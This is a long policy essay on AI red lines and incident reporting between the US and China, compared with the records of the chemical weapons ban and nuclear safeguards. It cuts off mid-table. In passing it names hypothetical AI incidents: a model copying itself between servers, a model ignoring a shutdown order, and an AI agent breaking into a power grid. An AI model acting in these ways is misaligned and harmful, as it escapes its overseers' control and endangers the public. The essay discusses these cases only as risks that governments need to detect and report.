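AI researchers disagree about whether fixed lines can work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics and five had other backgrounds. The interviewers asked about a red line for AI that automates AI research, defining a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response by developers or governments. Twenty of the 25 named such automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The group split over red lines, though almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent.

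Even supporters saw difficulties. A forecaster said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. A score on a particular test is easy to check, but a model can reach that score without being dangerous. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance. They also worried that a line set too early may block useful work and that one set too late is useless. One company researcher expected that any threshold set now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A former company researcher, though, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy."

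The sample is small and far from random. The interviewers invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who agreed came through referrals or professional contacts. They also asked about the full automation of AI research, which is an unusually hard case for a bright line because AI already helps with that research and full automation would probably arrive gradually. It is easier to draw a line at an event such as a copy of a model's weights leaving the company. The interviewees' doubts therefore count against capability thresholds more than against event triggers.

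Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without being asked. One wanted "mandatory reporting and monitoring" instead. Regular reports need no threshold, because a company files them every quarter whatever has happened, but someone still has to set one for urgent warnings to determine which events cannot wait for the next report.

### How the American-Chinese channel came about

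After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, both governments said they would hold talks on AI. On 20 September, after a weekend of meetings with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States wanted a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported. He argued that the two leading AI powers should be more open with each other, as they should be about any activity that crosses borders. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said this round of trade talks had included the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

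The leaders approved the idea during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House announced the result late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. Stan quotes the American text, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
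| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so both governments probably mean the same thing. But specialists normally use the term for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to keep quiet about a fault in an ordinary model could say it was not an SI incident. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which suggests that the AI channel is mainly civilian.

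Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that in October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked when the dialogue would meet and who would attend, referred the reporter to "the competent authorities". *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, had gone into more detail. It set out questions for November after speaking to people involved in the negotiations. These included what counts as a major risk, which behaviour by a model is a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, and what should happen if it fails to report them. The commentary argued that the two sides could not coordinate at all if they defined "major risk" differently. Someone close to the Chinese negotiators evidently thought the channel still needed agreed definitions.

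In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States hoped that it and China would compare methods of testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not define "serious". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert.

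Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, according to Bessent, they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That is broader than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that, according to Trump, the two discussed superintelligence but not its definition.

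It is unclear whether this conversation was the promised November exchange. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should cover next, still carried a note saying the exchange was due that month. By early December, neither government seems to have published an account of a separate session or a definition of an incident. The leaders plan to meet again in Miami, so the delay may be short, but for now the channel relies entirely on judgement.

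### The record of earlier hotlines

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and a defence line since 2008. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh review how both have performed in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Calls on the leaders' line went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. Officials must give 48 hours' notice to arrange a call on the defence line, which is far too slow for a model copying itself from server to server. China also left that line unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon dispute of 2023.

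The public record of crisis calls may look worse than the full record, since governments keep most calls secret and the press is more likely to report snubs than quiet successes. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, mentions one reported success. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley used the defence line to reassure his Chinese counterpart.

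Chinese officials did not want to talk after the embassy bombing in 1999 or the mid-air collision in 2001. A better definition would not have helped, because nobody doubted that these events were serious. Defenders of judgement can fairly conclude that a government's willingness to talk matters more than how a threshold is worded. But in both cases China blamed the United States for the event. An accident at a private company, or a theft by criminals, might be easier to discuss.

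The Soviet precedent gives more support to those who favor a defined trigger. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 and used it in several crises without an agreed list of occasions for its use. In 1971 they added an agreement that covered accidents with nuclear weapons and advance warning of some missile launches. The hotline had been useful for eight years without a defined trigger, but the two governments still thought one was worth adding.

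### Plans that start small

Several American specialists would set up a communication channel first and leave fixed thresholds for later. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article from the Institute for Security and Technology, emphasizes building a habit of talking before anything goes wrong.

Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, propose a voluntary channel between civilian agencies. The State Department and the foreign ministry could host it, each supported by technical specialists. Officials would use it routinely so that it still worked in an emergency. It would carry factual information about malfunctions, loss of control, misuse and theft by third parties, but not accusations. The governments would use a different channel for attacks that one blamed on the other, which would keep this one away from the kind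 of dispute that silenced the older lines. But a government often cannot tell at first whether an intrusion was an attack, an accident or the work of criminals, so it may not know which channel to use.

Even this design contains a threshold of sorts. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". The quoted requirement is a standard, so a government that had just discovered the theft of a model's weights could argue that no large-scale response was needed yet.

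A second IAPS plan comes closer to the opposing view. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a permanent forum modelled on the two countries' existing talks on military encounters at sea. Its first function would be to develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents. It would also set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Under this plan, governments would begin without a threshold because they need time to write one.

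The most cautious proposal came from Brookings. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that technical experts from both countries compare how they test models and reduce risks, with neither side asking for concessions. They explicitly reject the analyst Paul Triolo's suggestion that the two governments define red lines for cyber operations, model theft and similar matters. They say such lines might come "eventually", after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. They point to a May 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the US sent technical experts, China sent mostly political and foreign-policy officials, and the talks drifted into trade disputes.

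At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing", in which governments start by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said there that arms control was the wrong model at this stage because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data. His objection is much stronger against limits on capabilities, which need measurements that both sides accept, than against an agreement to call the other side when a model ignores an order to shut down.

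Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that starting small leaves out something essential. According to EconoTimes's summary of the article, the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical fault for an attack. The approach of specialists who want to build trust before agreeing on definitions depends on the first few incidents being mild.

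### Broad promises from other governments

Other governments made promises in November 2026 that leave just as much to judgement. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common limits, The Next Web reported. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

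Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced plans on 30 November for a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain would promote it while chairing the G20 in 2027. A disclosure rule would be a natural place to define an incident. But the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, so a text that every member could sign may have to be vague.

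Governments may agree on something firmer only after a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. The 1963 hotline, for example, followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the nuclear notification convention followed Chernobyl. This is a good prediction of when governments will sign, but it doesn't justify putting off the drafting. The convention's negotiators finished within months in 1986 partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued guidelines on reportable events the year before. And an irreversible AI crisis would leave no opportunity for an agreement afterwards.

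### What silence would mean

If two governments have a channel for reporting incidents but no agreed trigger for using it, each has to guess why the other is silent. There may have been no incident, or the other government may have missed it, thought it too minor to mention, or hidden it. With an agreed trigger, a government that knew about a qualifying incident could not excuse its silence by saying it thought the incident too minor.

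Suppose an AI agent on American servers breaks into the controls of a Chinese power grid. Before hearing from the US government, the Chinese government puts the chance of an accident at 80% and of an attack at 20%, and it assumes that the US government would not report an attack. If the two governments have agreed to report such break-ins, the Chinese government may expect to hear about 90% of accidents within a day. A day of silence then raises its estimate of an attack to 71%. With no agreed trigger, it may expect to hear about only 30% of accidents, and a day of silence raises its estimate to 26%.

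Without the trigger, Beijing can infer very little from American silence and has to rely on its general suspicions of the United States. The trigger gives Washington a strong reason to call, because Washington knows how Beijing will interpret silence. But American officials who failed to notice the accident would look guilty. A real attacker could also call and pretend that the break-in was an accident, so a caller would need to offer some evidence.

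Governments could reduce these dangers by agreeing to answer each other's questions. Either side could ask about any event that alarmed it, and the other would have to send a first reply within 24 hours, as governments already do when WHO asks about an outbreak. The government that asked would decide for itself what was serious, and anyone could check whether the reply arrived on time. This duty would also address the failure of 1999 and 2001, when calls went unanswered. But a government can ask only about what it has noticed. If thieves copied a model's weights from a company in California, Beijing would probably not notice, and would learn of the theft in time only if Washington had already agreed to report it.

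## Do fixed lines make governments act? The record on chemical weapons

The history of chemical weapons offers some evidence on whether governments act on lines they have drawn in advance. It is a good test because the ban on these weapons is about as close to a bright line as international law gets, and Syria broke it repeatedly while other governments watched.

### An absolute ban with numbers attached

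The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to make, keep or use chemical weapons under any circumstances. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects for compliance. Under the convention, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in "types and quantities" that fit that purpose. A cylinder of chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon if someone drops it from a helicopter to poison people. The definition also covers poisons invented after the convention was negotiated.

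Inspectors can't observe a purpose, so the treaty adds three lists, called schedules, with quantities that anyone can measure.

| List | Examples | Who must declare | Who can expect routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few or no civilian uses | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Sites making more than 100 g a year for research or medicine, or any amount for work on protection | All declared sites; no country may hold more than 1 tonne in total |
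| Schedule 2: limited civilian uses | BZ (an incapacitating drug), amiton, some ingredients of nerve agents | Plants handling more than 1 kg of BZ, 100 kg of the other listed poisons or 1 tonne of the ingredients a year | Plants handling more than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes respectively |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial uses | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants making more than 30 tonnes a year | Sites making more than 200 tonnes a year |

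These figures determine which factories must file declarations and which receive inspections, while the ban on chemical weapons applies to any quantity. A factory that makes 29 tonnes of phosgene a year does not have to declare it, but turning one kilogram of it into a weapon would still break the treaty. The figures are somewhat arbitrary, which does little harm because the ban does not depend on them. An AI agreement could use California's figure of 10²⁶ operations in a similar way, to identify the developers that must report, without implying that smaller models are safe.

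### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The treaty also has a procedure for suspected cheating. Any member can ask for a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host must let inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

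No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The First Review Conference told the inspectorate to stay ready to conduct one, and the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) continues a long series of reports that it is doing so. The United States accused Iran of violations in the treaty's early years but never requested a challenge inspection to check.

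The accuser bears most of the risk. It has to name a site, which may reveal how its spies learned of it. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused government used those 108 hours to clean up, that government can claim to have been cleared. It can also retaliate by demanding to inspect one of the accuser's laboratories. Each year that the procedure goes unused makes a request look more serious, and one made now would seem a grave diplomatic act. After years of gas attacks in Syria, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still called the procedure "uncharted territory". An AI agreement that relied on one government formally accusing another would probably have the same problem. Routine visits, or questions that either side may ask without alleging anything, are less likely to fall out of use.

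### Obama's line and the first attacks

Syria had not joined the treaty when its civil war began in 2011. According to the Arms Control Association, observers widely took a Syrian foreign ministry spokesman's remarks in July 2012 as the first confirmation that the country had chemical weapons. A month later a reporter asked Barack Obama whether he envisaged using the American military, if only to secure those weapons.

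Obama's reply drew two red lines. The official transcript, Public Papers of the Presidents' *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters Following a Press Briefing* (2012), shows that he first set the line at "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". A few sentences later he promised "enormous consequences" for movement or use, without mentioning quantity. He applied the warning to "other players on the ground" as well as to Bashar al-Assad's government. He didn't say what the consequences would be, only that crossing the line would change his "calculus".

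A small attack might not count under the first version, but a single shell would count under the second, as would a lorry carrying weapons to a safer depot. The reply is imprecise in the same way as the failed red lines Altman studied. It answered a question at a press briefing, so nobody had negotiated the wording with allies or matched it to a military plan.

The attacks that followed were small. In March 2013 about two dozen people died at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, and the government and the rebels blamed each other. Doctors and activists reported further cases around Damascus and in the north that spring. In April the White House told Congress that American agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that the government had used sarin on a small scale. In June it said it was highly confident, estimated that the attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, and promised military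 support to the opposition. This response was far from enormous, and Assad's commanders might reasonably have concluded that they were still well short of using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons.

### Ghouta and the missing votes

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to the American government's figure of 1,429. Obama (2013), in *On The Use of Chemical Weapons by Syrian Government*, called it the worst chemical attack of the century.

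UN inspectors had arrived in Damascus three days before the Ghouta attack to look into earlier allegations. They reached Ghouta five days after the attack, and on 16 September they reported clear and convincing evidence of sarin and surface-to-surface rockets. The UN had asked them only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. But they published the angles at which two rockets had struck, and outsiders used these to trace the rockets' paths back to a government base more than 9 km away. Weapons analysts later estimated that the larger type of rocket could fly only about 2 km. Other evidence still implicated the government, but the episode shows that when investigators are not allowed to assign blame, outsiders may try to do it themselves and make mistakes.

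Politicians began deciding how to respond before the report came out. On 29 August the House of Commons rejected, by 285 votes to 272, a motion that supported military action only in principle and required a second vote before any British attack. Many members remembered the faulty intelligence that had preceded the invasion of Iraq. Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would ask Congress first. A Senate committee approved the use of force by 10 votes to 7. Neither full chamber voted on the measure, which was at risk of defeat in the House of Representatives.

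By then Obama was describing the line differently. *Two Red Lines* (2013), a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, quotes him as saying that "my credibility is not on the line", because the world had drawn this line and Congress had endorsed it. He had a point about the norm, since nearly every country had renounced chemical weapons. But no treaty required the United States to bomb anyone who used them, so the promise of consequences was his own.

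After Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by giving up his weapons, Russia took up the idea and agreed on a plan with the United States on 14 September. Syria joined the Convention the same day. By June 2014 an international mission had removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals from a country at war, and specialists destroyed most of them abroad, partly on an American ship. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

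### How chlorine wore the line down

In April 2014, before the last of those chemicals had been shipped out, helicopters began dropping barrels of chlorine on villages in the north-west. Chlorine is not on any of the three schedules, because cities need it to clean their water. Syria could keep it without declaring it and deny that it was a weapon. It also kills far fewer people than sarin, so each attack looked too small to go to war over.

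Under the Convention's definition, chlorine meant to hurt people is a chemical weapon whether or not the schedules list it. Governments nonetheless treated it as something less and responded more weakly. Obama said in May 2015 that chlorine had not historically been listed as a chemical weapon, although using it in this way was prohibited.

On 6 March 2015 the Security Council condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon and resolved to impose coercive measures if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again. Ten days later, barrels of chlorine killed a family of six in the town of Sarmin. The Council imposed no measures in response, and when Western members proposed sanctions nearly two years later, after a joint UN and OPCW investigation had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks, Russia and China vetoed them.

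This result counts against fixed lines more than Ghouta does. Obama set his line alone and in loose terms, but the Council agreed on its line in writing and specified a response. It still did not act, because any permanent member could veto action.

Donald Trump did use force. In April 2017 sarin killed about 90 people in Khan Shaykhun, and three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airfield from which it said the attack was launched. Chlorine attacks continued, mostly without reprisal. On 7 April 2018 a gas cylinder landed on an apartment building in Douma, near Damascus, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500 by Greengarden's account. The United States, Britain and France hit three sites with missiles a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the building.

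### Who may name the attacker

The International Peace Institute (2017) notes that OPCW investigators can deploy in less than a day. Authority was a bigger problem than speed. From 2015, the joint investigation had the power to name culprits, and it blamed Islamic State for mustard gas attacks. Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal in late 2017, around the time the investigation blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack.

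The OPCW, where no member has a veto, then took over the task. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let its inspectorate identify those responsible. In April 2020 the inspectorate's new team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this as the inspectorate's first formal finding that a member had used chemical weapons. In July the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved and to correct its original declaration. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended its vote and some other rights.

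The penalty came just over four years after the attack, and it was slight. A finding that late can support a prosecution or a historical record, but it cannot guide a government that must decide within a week whether to cut off a rival's chip supply. Part of the delay was avoidable, though, because more than a year passed before the team had a mandate.

### What has turned up since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let in inspectors, who are still discovering how much he had kept. The OPCW has information on more than 100 locations, besides the 26 that Syria had declared, that may have been connected to chemical weapons. As of May 2026, 19 of the 26 problems it had identified in Syria's declaration remained open, and some of them involved large quantities of agent. Inspectors found a chemical warfare agent in buried, decaying barrels, and 75 undeclared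 cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

That month inspectors also found dozens of undeclared munitions. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reports that 42 of them were aerial bombs and that the OPCW verified their destruction in August. The Executive Council then restored Syria's voting rights, according to *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (Euronews, 2026). In early November, inspectors identified suspected production equipment (Ibrahim, 2026).

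The concealment does not mean the inspectors were careless. *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* (2021) says the UN inspectors in Iraq did excellent detective work but could never guarantee that nothing was left. Confirming that a declared bomb is gone is much easier than confirming that no other bombs exist.

### Did the red line fail or work?

Critics say the line failed because Assad crossed it and no force followed. He kept using gas. *Nowhere to Hide* (Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend, 2019) counts 336 chemical attacks in the war, attributes about 98% of them to the government, and finds that roughly nine in ten came after Ghouta. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) also stresses that Assad continued the attacks after the OPCW verified that his declared stockpile had been destroyed.

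Defenders reply that the threat achieved more than missiles could have. Syria gave up its declared arsenal to avoid airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Bombing the depots might have released the chemicals or left them open to looting, and within a year Islamic State held much of the country's east.

Both readings are partly right. The line did not deter chemical attacks before Ghouta or the later use of chlorine. It largely succeeded in forcing Syria to disarm, though less completely than it seemed in 2014. That success came while a military strike still looked possible, so it is at least as much evidence for credible threats as for clear lines.

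Whether lines make *governments* act is easier to judge from several crossings side by side.

| Attack | Deaths | Line already in place | What other governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Perhaps 5,000 | 1925 treaty banning use, with no agreed response | Condemned it; no UN sanctions |
| Small sarin attacks, Syria, early 2013 | 100 to 150 | Obama's | US promised military support to rebels |
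| Ghouta, 2013 | Up to 1,429 | Obama's | US threatened strikes; disarmament deal |
| Sarmin, 2015 | 6 | Security Council resolution with promised measures | No sanctions |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | About 90 | Resolution and Convention | US strike within three days |
| Douma, 2018 | About 43 | Resolution and Convention | Three-country strike within a week |

In these cases, the wording of the line was a poor predictor of whether governments acted. The most explicit promise led to no action, and the two quickest uses of force came from a president who had inherited the line and did not wait for an official finding. Governments' interests explain much of the rest, since several Western governments wanted Iraq to hold out against Iran in 1988.

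The line still influenced Washington. By July 2013 the war had killed more than 100,000 people, nearly all with ordinary weapons, and the United States had not threatened to bomb Assad for it. Gas accounted for little more than 1% of the deaths, even on the highest estimate for Ghouta, yet its use brought the United States close to war. For AI, this counts in favour of event triggers and against relying on damage alone.

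### Why gas and not shells

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price attributed this special treatment to a taboo that grew out of particular historical accidents, beginning with a declaration at The Hague in 1899 that banned gas shells before any army had them. He did not think military uselessness or fear of retaliation could explain it, since armies have given up few other weapons for those reasons. He argued that the taboo became powerful partly because it covered all chemical weapons, without sorting them into more and less cruel kinds.

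The 1899 declaration did not prevent the use of gas in the First World War. It covered only projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas, so when Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915, Germany's defenders could say it had kept to the wording. The prohibition still survived. In Price's view, a breach does not by itself end a taboo, and how people react to the breach matters more. Assad's government denied every chemical attack, which suggests it thought admitting them would harm it.

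Price's history gives reason to hope that a line can last, but it also suggests that one can take a long time to build. Nearly a century passed between the Hague declaration and the Convention.

### Whether backing down costs credibility

Critics of Obama said that by not bombing Syria he taught every adversary to ignore American threats, and some blamed him for Russia's seizure of Crimea six months later. If they are right, an AI threshold that governments fail to enforce once would be worse than no threshold.

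Daryl Press tested this kind of claim in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), using records of what leaders said privately about their opponents. Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines during the Berlin crises and let them pass. American officials did not grow more dismissive of his threats, and during the Cuban missile crisis they took the danger of Soviet retaliation very seriously. Press concluded that leaders judge a threat mainly by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to do so. Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), which studied crises before the First World War, reached a compatible conclusion.

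Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagree. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), they examined a large set of disputes between states and found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face challenges later. They also pointed out a problem with studying crises one at a time. If a reputation for weakness invites challenges, much of its effect is on whether a crisis starts at all, and a historian who reads the minutes of a crisis already under way will miss it.

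That criticism seems right, but their statistics also have a problem. A country that is weak, or that cares little about a region, is more likely both to back down and to be challenged, and control variables cannot fully separate this from the effect of backing down itself. Crimea fits either explanation, because Russia had far more at stake there than the United States did, and a large local advantage. Backing down probably does some harm, but the harm is narrower than Obama's critics claimed and greatest when the same opponent tests the same line again. Assad's use of chlorine looks like an example. For AI, this would mean that letting one theft of model weights go unanswered mainly weakens the rule on weight theft, and need not discredit every other promise between the two governments.

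### What carries over to AI incidents

A limit of zero is easier to maintain than a limit set at some amount. Schelling's reason was that enemies can understand it without talking. Syria adds another reason, that uncertain evidence can more easily show it has been crossed. If five alleged attacks are each 60% likely to be real, independently of one another, the chance that at least one is real is 99%, so a line at zero has almost certainly been crossed. The chance that at least four are real is only 34%, so if "a whole bunch" means at least four, that line probably has not been crossed. Several uncertain reports would add up in the same way under a rule against any unauthorised copy of a listed model's weights. But enough weak or faked reports will make any line at zero look broken, so the first response should be an inquiry.

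Governments should also agree on who will investigate, and on the investigator's right to name a culprit, before an incident gives any of them a culprit to protect. In Syria, investigators gained that right after the Ghouta attack, lost it when a veto blocked its renewal, and regained it through a forum where a majority could prevail. Who might investigate AI incidents is a separate problem. Investigators also need steady funding. Koblentz warns that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, just as Syria has opened its sites.

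Ordinary AI agents are fairly similar to chlorine. The same coding agent can help a company find flaws in its own software or help a thief break into someone else's. If an agreement lists only the most dangerous models, attackers will use unlisted ones, and each attack will do less damage. A definition based on purpose would cover these attacks, as the Convention covered chlorine, but it would achieve little unless governments had already decided how to respond to smaller cases.

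### Where the comparison breaks

AI has no agreed taboo like the one on chemical weapons. Few people are as horrified by a copied file as by gassed children, so a government that overlooked a theft of model weights would face much less public anger than one that overlooked the chemical attack on Ghouta. AI also has no single forbidden substance to test for. Sarin in a blood sample is strong evidence that someone has used a nerve agent, but the traces of a harmful AI system may look like those of a harmless one. Destruction is also harder to verify, because inspectors can watch a bomb being destroyed but have no way to confirm that every copy of a file is gone.

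Other differences make AI the easier case. Syria's attacks were deliberate, so admitting one meant confessing to a crime, but a government can report an accident at a private company without doing so. The responses considered in Syria were also the most drastic kind, up to and including war. Governments' hesitation to bomb each other's allies is therefore weak evidence about whether they would contact each other after an AI incident.

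### Evidence that would settle it

Some of the missing evidence may already be in The Hague. Syria's new authorities have given the OPCW 34 sealed boxes of documents, and three more containing over 7,500 pages. If these include orders or minutes from 2013 and 2014, they could show whether commanders kept the early attacks small because of Obama's warning, and whether they chose chlorine because they expected no punishment. Either motive would be good evidence that those a threshold is meant to restrain pay attention to where it is set.

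It is harder to establish whether drawing a line makes a government act. The six attacks in the table differ in too many ways besides the line, and historians tend to focus on the crossings that became famous. A fairer test would take every credible allegation of chemical weapons use since 1925 and compare the responses to attacks of similar size with and without a prior commitment to respond. For AI, the test would be whether governments report incidents on an agreed list sooner and more often than equally serious incidents left off it, which nobody can measure until such a list exists.

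## Can a measured quantity stand in for a danger? The record of nuclear safeguards

The ban on chemical weapons could set its limit at zero because chemicals such as sarin have almost no peaceful use. Plutonium is harder to ban because several countries legally extract tonnes of it from used reactor fuel. No instrument can account for every gram, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons, had to decide how much missing material should cause concern.

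### Turning "a bomb" into kilograms

The IAEA's unit is the "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which inspectors can no longer rule out a bomb. For uranium, inspectors count only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and about 4% of the fuel in most power stations. Uranium containing 20% or more uranium-235 counts as highly enriched.

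The agency also estimates how quickly a well-prepared state could turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. These estimates guide its timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should detect a sudden loss.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
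| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, and the agency may relax them for a state where it has found no sign of secret nuclear work. Even under the standard goals, a state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before inspectors were due to detect the diversion.

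Inspectors also have to accept some mistakes. Their sampling plans aim for a 90% chance of detecting a loss where they need high assurance and a 20% chance where they need little. They usually keep the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less.

### What a plant's accounts can reveal

In a store of sealed fuel rods, inspectors can count the items, and any difference from the records means something is wrong. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, which then moves through pipes and tanks as liquid and powder. There, inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with the stock they measure at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", and it is almost never zero because of measurement error.

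Suppose a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, which the IAEA considers achievable at such plants. The standard error, the typical gap that measurement alone produces, is 80 kg. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors have to ignore any gap below 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. To catch a real loss nine times in ten, they need it to be another 1.28 standard errors larger, or about 2.93 in total. That is 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities.

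If someone removed only 8 kg, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing was missing. Inspectors could lower the alarm threshold enough to catch 90% of such losses, but they would then get a false alarm in about 88% of the years when nothing was missing.

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes a similar calculation that Marvin Miller of MIT made in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was then being planned. Miller found that the smallest loss that could be detected with 95% probability was 246 kg. The IAEA had already conceded that it could not reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity at large plants, and had adopted an easier goal based on what its instruments could detect. It later seems to have dropped that goal too. Lyman suspects that dropping it may have served to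 hide how poor the accounting was.

### How inspectors narrow the gap

One remedy is to balance the accounts more often, so that less plutonium passes through, and less error builds up, between one balance and the next. For the same plant, the figures are:

| Accounts balanced | Plutonium handled in the period | Standard error | Loss caught 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 234 kg |
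| Monthly | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 20 kg |
| Weekly | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 4.5 kg |

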